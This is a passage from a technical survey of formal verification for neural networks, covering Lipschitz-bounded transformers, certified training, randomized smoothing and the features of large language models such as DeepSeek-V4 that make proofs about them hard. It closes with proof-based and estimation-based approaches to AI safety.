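Kim and colleagues propose using the negative squared distance between the query and the key as the score, with both computed from the same matrix. This gives a finite bound, but the bound grows with the length of the text. Limiting the size of the inputs also gives a finite bound, because it stops c from growing.

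In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the sensitivity of a language model with 145 million parameters. After every training step, they cap how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector, and they limit the root mean square of each word's embedding to 1. They also divide attention scores by the number of entries in the key, rather than by the square root of that number. This puts a known limit on attention's sensitivity as long as the queries, keys and values stay small.

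They also change the residual connection. If a block has a bound of 1, then x + block(x) can double a change, and 24 doublings multiply it by almost 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average instead,

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

where N is the number of layers. The average of two 1-Lipschitz functions is itself 1-Lipschitz, so depth alone no longer increases the bound. They divide GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope, and omit layer normalization entirely. Without the caps on the weights, training this modified model failed.

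The table shows how often each model predicted the next token of web text correctly. The weight cap, adjusted for the matrix's shape, limits how far a matrix can stretch a vector. The last column gives the largest value in the models' activations on a batch of text.

| Weight cap | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
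| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| None (ordinary baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 is far weaker than the baseline. Its loss is about 1.77 higher, roughly 25 times the increase from using sparsemax and LeakyReLU and removing normalization in Somani's model. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound too large to certify anything. At that bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of around 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

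The bound rises so steeply because the calculation multiplies worst cases. It first computes the largest activations that the weight caps allow at each layer, then uses them to bound the sensitivity of attention. With a cap of 16, the two matrices of a feed-forward part can together stretch a vector by a factor of up to 256. These larger activations also raise the attention bound, and both effects compound with depth.

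Real text seems to produce activations far below this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ exceeded 160. Activations would be far larger if every matrix stretched its input as much as the calculation allows, so the true limit on the model's sensitivity is probably much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. But one batch cannot prove this, and small activations can still change quickly, as the output of layer normalization does near zero. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter calculations, which consider several layers together, to future work.

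Limiting sensitivity conflicted less with performance on smaller tasks. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached a loss of 1.29 with a sensitivity bound below 2, while a larger public baseline had a loss of 1.47, though its developer may not have tuned it carefully. On CIFAR-10, two simple networks both reached about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound was also more robust to attack. Some of the sensitivity that ordinary training produces is therefore unnecessary, at least on easy problems.

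*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists several attempts to use Lipschitz bounds to certify vision transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz bounds more useful for stabilising training. For text, they describe an alternative that measures distance by the number of edits to the input. A single run of the network certifies that a certain number of edits cannot change the answer. This guarantee is easier to interpret than a radius around an embedding.

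### Training with interval bounds

Training can also make a network easy to verify without a fixed limit on its sensitivity. Certified training computes interval bounds on the margin and penalises the network when the worst-case margin is low. Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but this training can move the weights towards values that make the bounds tighter.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared several such methods on a seven-layer convolutional network, searching automatically for the best settings of each. In the table, IBP means plain interval training. SABR computes intervals only for a smaller box around a damaging input that an attack has found. MTL-IBP combines the interval penalty with the ordinary loss on attacked inputs. Changes to the image are measured in brightness steps, and every value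 can change at once.

| Data set | Largest change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

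Ordinary CIFAR-10 models reach 95% clean accuracy. Certified training lowers this by at least 13 points for changes of two steps and by about 40 points for eight. Progress at eight steps has stalled. Plain interval training had already reached 35.0% certified accuracy in 2021, and newer methods mainly offer different compromises between clean and certified accuracy.

Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test images, as is usual in the field. When they used separate images to choose settings, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new data.

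The final proofs still need a verifier. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image, which took 1,585 hours for the SABR networks at two steps. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and led to the same conclusions.

LipNeXt can be roughly compared with the small interval-trained networks, because on CIFAR-10 a Euclidean radius of 108/255 includes every change of up to 1.95 steps per value. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at that radius, even with 512 million parameters and generated training images, while the interval-trained networks certify about 64% for almost the same range of changes per value. However, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is more than ten points higher, and its radius also covers much larger changes to individual pixels.

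### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the certified Euclidean radius is

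σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

The network can contain attention, normalization or anything else, because the proof uses only the noise. Brau and colleagues show that the guarantee is also a Lipschitz certificate. If p(x) is the probability that the network chooses a given class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, however sensitive the original network is. The guarantee applies to the vote over many noisy runs, not to a single run of the network.

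No program can compute p exactly for a large network, so programs estimate a lower bound from samples. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states the result as a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − α, for a chosen error rate α. Certainty would need infinitely many samples. With 10,000 samples and an error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ. Hu and colleagues object that this small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical. Each image also takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most published evaluations use at most 1,000 images.

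The method accepts any network, but the network must classify noisy inputs correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using non-Gaussian noise and limiting the sum of the changes to all pixel values. With uniform noise and a limit of 0.5, a network trained on noisy images had a certified accuracy of 69.8%, while one trained normally had 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. At a limit of 3, the first network's certified accuracy fell to 29.2%. A diffusion model can instead remove the noise before the image reaches an existing classifier, so the classifier doesn't need retraining.

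Heavy noise allows large certified radii but hides details, which lowers accuracy at small radii, while light noise does the reverse. Sun and colleagues therefore train a second network to choose the noise level σ for each image. The proof could fail if σ differed between neighbouring images, so the method also smooths the second network and certifies that its choice stays the same nearby. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the classifier and the second network. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise, and took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

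## The parts of a current large language model

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model whose weights anyone can download, on April 24, 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 61 layers and a context of one million tokens. Randomized smoothing doesn't require analyzing a network's internals, but most other verification methods have to bound the network's operations. V4-Pro contains several operations that the small transformers in published proofs lack.

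### Feed-forward units that multiply

The feed-forward part of an ordinary transformer applies an activation function f to weighted sums of its inputs. A gated unit computes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

f(xW) ⊗ xV,

where W and V are weight matrices and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SwiGLU, the version in V4-Pro, uses the Swish function, x·σ(x), for f. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the other model families that adopted it.

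Both factors depend on the input, so the verifier must handle the same kind of product as in attention. Replacing Swish with ReLU does not help much. If both weights are 1, the unit computes ReLU(x)·x, which equals x² for positive x, so fixing the sign of every ReLU's input no longer leaves a linear program. Dropping f gives a bilinear layer, xW ⊗ xV, which computes exact products. Networks of these layers can compute any polynomial, so the ∃ℝ-hardness argument for squaring units applies to them.

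The margin after a single bilinear layer is a quadratic function of the layer's input. A fast exact method can maximise a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball, but over a box the problem is NP-hard. The method does not extend to deep networks, because a second layer raises the degree of the polynomial to 4, a third to 8, and so on.

For SwiGLU, a verifier can combine existing methods by bounding Swish with straight lines and the product with planes. The difficulty is that there are many products, each with its own error. For each token, every layer of V4-Pro runs seven small feed-forward networks of 3,072 units each, which makes 21,504 products per layer and 1.3 million in the whole model.

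SwiGLU also has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, because the larger one factor is, the faster the product changes with the other. *Hista and Numca* points out that a bound does exist on any limited set of inputs, and V4-Pro happens to impose such limits. During training, its developers restricted xV to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10, because extreme values were disrupting the process. Restricting a number v to that range is piecewise linear, since it equals

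ReLU(v + 10) − ReLU(v − 10) − 10.

With these limits, no product exceeds 100 in magnitude, however loose the bounds from earlier layers are. The slope of each product with respect to its two weighted sums is at most about 15.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has similar limits. It replaces SwiGLU with an activation called SiTU (LMSYS, 2026). According to a third-party summary of the model's technical report, *Kimi K3*, SiTU smoothly caps both factors and keeps every output within 100.

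### What the multiplication adds

Designers adopted gated units because they lowered the loss. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained transformers with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers to fill in missing stretches of web text. Gated layers need three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced their units from 3,072 to 2,048 to make their parameter count and computation match those of ungated layers.

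| Feed-forward layer | Formula | Loss | Difference from ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(xW) | 1.677 | |
| GELU | GELU(xW) | 1.679 | +0.002 |
| Swish | Swish(xW) | 1.683 | +0.006 |
| GLU | σ(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.663 | −0.014 |
| Bilinear | xW ⊗ xV | 1.648 | −0.029 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.645 | −0.032 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.636 | −0.041 |
| GEGLU | GELU(xW) ⊗ xV | 1.633 | −0.044 |

The bilinear layer, which has no activation function, achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's gain. Among the layers without a gate, smooth activation functions did no better than ReLU. So most of the benefit comes from the product, which is hard to bound, and little comes from smoothness. Each loss comes from a single run. In shorter runs that Shazeer repeated, the standard deviation was 0.003 to 0.010, so the difference between SwiGLU and GEGLU means little.

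The results after further training on language-understanding tasks are less clear. On SuperGLUE, a collection of such tasks, the average score was 72.8 with ReLU, 73.8 with the bilinear layer and 74.6 with SwiGLU. On the older GLUE collection, the bilinear layer did no better than ReLU.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success, attributing it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons for it as poorly understood.

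Squared ReLU, which NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models use, is a compromise for verification. Since ReLU(x)² = ReLU(x)·x, it is a ReGLU unit whose two weight matrices are the same. It still involves multiplication, but it depends on only one number, so a verifier can bound it with a tangent below and a chord above. Over a range of width w, the chord's error is at most w²/4. When a verifier uses a plane to bound the product of two independent numbers, each with a range of width w, the error can reach w².

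Verification may also benefit from changes that designers want for other reasons. Computing the activation slows down the hardware, so *DeepSeek-V4* proposes replacing SwiGLU with a function that needs no exponentials or divisions. If the new function also had no gate, it would remove the products.

### Positions and attention

Attention by itself does not depend on word order. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds this information by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query at position i is rotated by iθ and the key at position j by jθ, their dot product depends on their positions only through the difference i − j.

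For a text of fixed length, these angles are constants. The rotation is then an orthogonal matrix, which linear bound propagation treats like any other weight matrix. If a property allows words to be inserted or deleted, later words change position, and the verifier has to check each possible set of angles separately. V4-Pro rotates only 64 of the 512 entries in each query and key. Kimi K3 has no position embeddings. Raschka knows of no earlier leading model without them (*Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

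V4-Pro uses RMS normalization throughout, so a verifier must handle the division described earlier. It also normalizes each query and key just before attention. Apart from the learned scale, this limits the length of each to √512, so after division by √512 the attention score lies between −22.6 and 22.6. The normalization prevents the unlimited growth of queries and keys that leaves ordinary dot-product attention without a Lipschitz bound. The guarantee is still weak, because a key with a score at the top of this range gets about 10¹⁹ times the attention weight of one at the bottom.

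V4-Pro also adds a learned constant to softmax's denominator, so a head's total attention can be close to zero. This has the same effect as adding one position with a fixed score and a value of zero, so existing softmax bounds cover it.

The methods that make a context of a million tokens affordable are much harder to bound. In about half the layers, V4-Pro merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, using softmax weights. It then computes an index score for each entry,

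w₁ReLU(q₁·k) + w₂ReLU(q₂·k) + …,

and attends only to the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. The weights w, the queries q and the key k all depend on the text, so each term multiplies three varying quantities. In most of the other layers, the model merges 128 tokens at a time and attends to every entry. Both kinds of layer also attend directly to the 128 most recent tokens.

Selecting the top entries makes the output discontinuous. If a tiny change swaps the entries ranked 1,024th and 1,025th, the first drops out of the attention calculation and the second enters. The index score takes little compute but is only a rough guide to the attention score, so the entry that drops out may have had a large attention weight. A verifier could stay sound by allowing each entry that might or might not be selected any weight from zero up to its usual maximum, but the bounds would become loose if there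 were many such entries.

The residual connections have also changed. V4-Pro carries four parallel vectors for each token, which form the rows of a matrix X, and mixes them at every layer by multiplying X by a matrix B. B has no negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to one, so it cannot stretch a vector, as in the Lipschitz networks described earlier. But V4-Pro computes B from X itself, using exponentials and 20 rounds of rescaling, so a small change in X also changes B. The constraint on B therefore limits how large BX can be, but not how quickly it changes with X.

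### Experts and sudden jumps

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion of them for each token. Every layer contains 384 feed-forward networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. A router scores the experts for each token and runs the six with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighting each by a factor that depends on its expert's score.

Suppose experts i and j tie for sixth place, and each would receive the weight p. An arbitrarily small change to the input can then replace one with the other, which changes the layer's output by

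p(Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x)),

where E stands for an expert's output. If p is 0.2 and the two experts output 5 and −5, the output jumps by 2. No finite Lipschitz bound covers such a point. Linear bounds can cover it, but they have to include everything between the two values.

Once a verifier knows which experts run, the layer is an ordinary gated network, so in principle the verifier can treat each choice of experts as a separate case. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose six experts out of 384, for each token in each layer. Most of these choices are impossible under a small perturbation, because only experts with scores close to the sixth-highest can enter or leave the selection. In the first three layers, a fixed table assigns experts based on the token's identity, so changes to the embedding cannot affect the choice.

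The jump is smaller when the competing experts give similar outputs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) derives a Lipschitz bound for a smooth kind of routing, which blends all the experts instead of selecting a few. The bound has one term for the experts' sensitivity and another for the router's. The router term can be large if two experts give very different outputs where the router switches between them.

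Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, used randomized smoothing to certify that models with routing keep the same label for a text when a limited number of words change. The method repeatedly hides a random fifth of the words and takes a vote over the model's answers. In the two models the team analysed layer by layer, changing the input sent more than half of the tokens to a different set of experts.

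The team could not certify any text when it required the experts to stay the same. Instead, it certified that the selected experts stay within a larger pool, for example 12 out of 60, and then applied smoothing to a model restricted to that pool. The table shows results for 100 film-review sentences. "Broken" is the share of certificates for which an attack found a counterexample within the certified limit.

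| Model | Parameters | Smoothing alone: certified | Broken | With expert pools: certified | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16 billion | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42 billion | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

The method allows a 10% chance of failure, so its certificates are not proofs in the sense used for the other networks. In the worst setting tested, attacks broke 17% of the certificates even with expert pools.

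The broken certificates are more likely to come from the method's estimating a constant in the proof from samples, instead of bounding it, than from routing, which Wang and colleagues blame. That estimate could invalidate certificates for models without routing as well. Wang and colleagues argue that smoothing assumes a fixed sequence of computations, but the theory requires only that the model always give the same output for the same input, which a model with routing can do. The pools reduced the number of certificates by a third to 60%, so part of the improvement may come from declining to certify difficult texts.

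### Four-bit and eight-bit numbers

V4-Pro stores the weights of its experts as 4-bit numbers. This doesn't make a proof harder, because the weights are constants and a verifier can use the exact stored values. Rounding values that vary with the input does make a proof harder, because it turns a smooth function into a step function.

Rounding to V4-Pro's 8-bit format can change a number by about 6%, and rounding to its 4-bit format can change it by 20%, or more for the smallest numbers. V4-Pro uses 4-bit arithmetic for the queries and keys that determine the index scores, so rounding can affect which entries receive attention. The smallest perturbations in the tests on GPT-2's heads were 0.1% of a vector's length. A change of that size could disappear in 8-bit rounding, or push a number to the next value the format can represent.

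A verifier can treat rounding as an extra bounded error at each operation, but errors of this size would quickly make the bounds useless in a deep network. Reasoning about the exact rounding is also difficult, and the general-purpose software verifiers described earlier could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

DeepSeek has removed one obstacle to proofs about the running program, though. Its programs perform each calculation in a fixed order, whatever other requests the computer is processing, so the same input gives exactly the same output.

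### Quality, computation and stability

The reasons designers chose these parts partly predict how the parts affect a verifier. SwiGLU uses multiplication to improve quality for the same amount of computation. The limits on SwiGLU, the extra normalization of queries and keys, and the constraint on the residual matrix all make training steadier by keeping numbers within fixed limits, which a verifier can also use. Expert routing, selective attention and low-precision numbers save computation or memory, and all introduce jumps.

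With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would take roughly 33 times as much computation as using 49 billion. Developers can put these savings toward a larger model or more training, so giving them up would also reduce quality.

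The trend is towards more selection. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts for each token. Raschka notes that most of the model's new components are there for efficiency. In November 2026, K3.1 Pro replaced full attention in 24 of its 93 layers with attention that selects at most 2,048 positions, which adds another source of jumps.

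### Size or architecture

V4-Pro has about ten times as many layers as the six-layer sentiment classifier that Liu and colleagues verified, and uses more than 5,000 times as many weights per token. The first transformer proofs covered sentences of at most 32 words, so the difference in context length is even larger.

Nobody can verify such a model, and its size is not the only reason. Certificates exist for LipNeXt, which has 2 billion parameters, while the competition's vision transformers are hard to verify with about 70,000. Removing the division in layer normalization also made small text models far easier to verify without changing their size.

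Even a version of V4-Pro built only from ReLUs and weight matrices would be far too large for current solvers, which already fail on many instances in the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark. Adding layers without otherwise changing the architecture also loosens the bounds, as it did in the Yelp models.

Architecture and size interact, so these comparisons do not give a percentage for each cause. Architecture determines how much precision a verifier loses at each step, and size determines the number of steps. Replacing the difficult parts would allow proofs about larger models, but that change alone would not make them possible for a model with 61 layers.

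### Three responses

One response is to redesign language models so that people can prove things about them, as Somani did with GPT-2 and others have done with Lipschitz bounds. The main objection is that both approaches raised the loss, and a tight Lipschitz bound raised it severely. A developer who also gave up expert routing and selective attention would need much more computation to run a model of the same size. Supporters can point out that some of the changes do little harm. Replacing GELU with LeakyReLU barely raised the loss in Somani's work, and some of the limits that stabilize training also help with proofs.

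A different approach leaves the network unchanged and proves something about its outputs or the system around it. In the formal mathematics tests in *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, a solution counts only if a separate program accepts the proof. The check doesn't depend on how the network found the proof, so it doesn't require bounds on any of the network's layers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general version of this idea with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. For a robot, the specification might forbid collisions, and the world model would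 have to describe how the robot and nearby people can move.

The usual objection is that the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out the specific threats. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the approach to the models that structural engineers use to estimate how much force a building can withstand.

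Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates, and the model can allow for uncertainty by including more outcomes than are possible. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. The approach seems most promising where people can describe the environment precisely, as with mathematical proofs, and weakest for a general assistant whose effects depend on how people respond to it.

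ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, wants to replace proofs with principled estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) presents these as a third option beside interpretability and formal verification. The method is to assume that quantities are unrelated and revise the estimate if there is a reason to think otherwise. In the earlier example of random error terms, assuming that their signs are unrelated gives an estimate of the typical total, which is far below the worst case that a proof must allow for.

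ARC mainly uses such estimates to predict rare failures. To see an event that occurs once in a billion inputs, a tester would have to run the model about a billion times. An estimate derived from the weights could take much less computation.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this works for ReLU networks with random weights. The task is to find a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution. For a single ReLU, a formula gives the average. If the input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method carries the mean, the variance and further measures of a distribution's shape through the layers, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation,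 and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

The main objection is that trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones, because training creates relationships between the weights that the estimate must account for. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, following a network through training, will be much harder. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. But ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters for which ARC would consider even matching the accuracy of sampling a major breakthrough.

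Even a good estimate that assumes independent errors would not rule out a counterexample, because an attacker can search for the rare input on which the errors all have the same sign.
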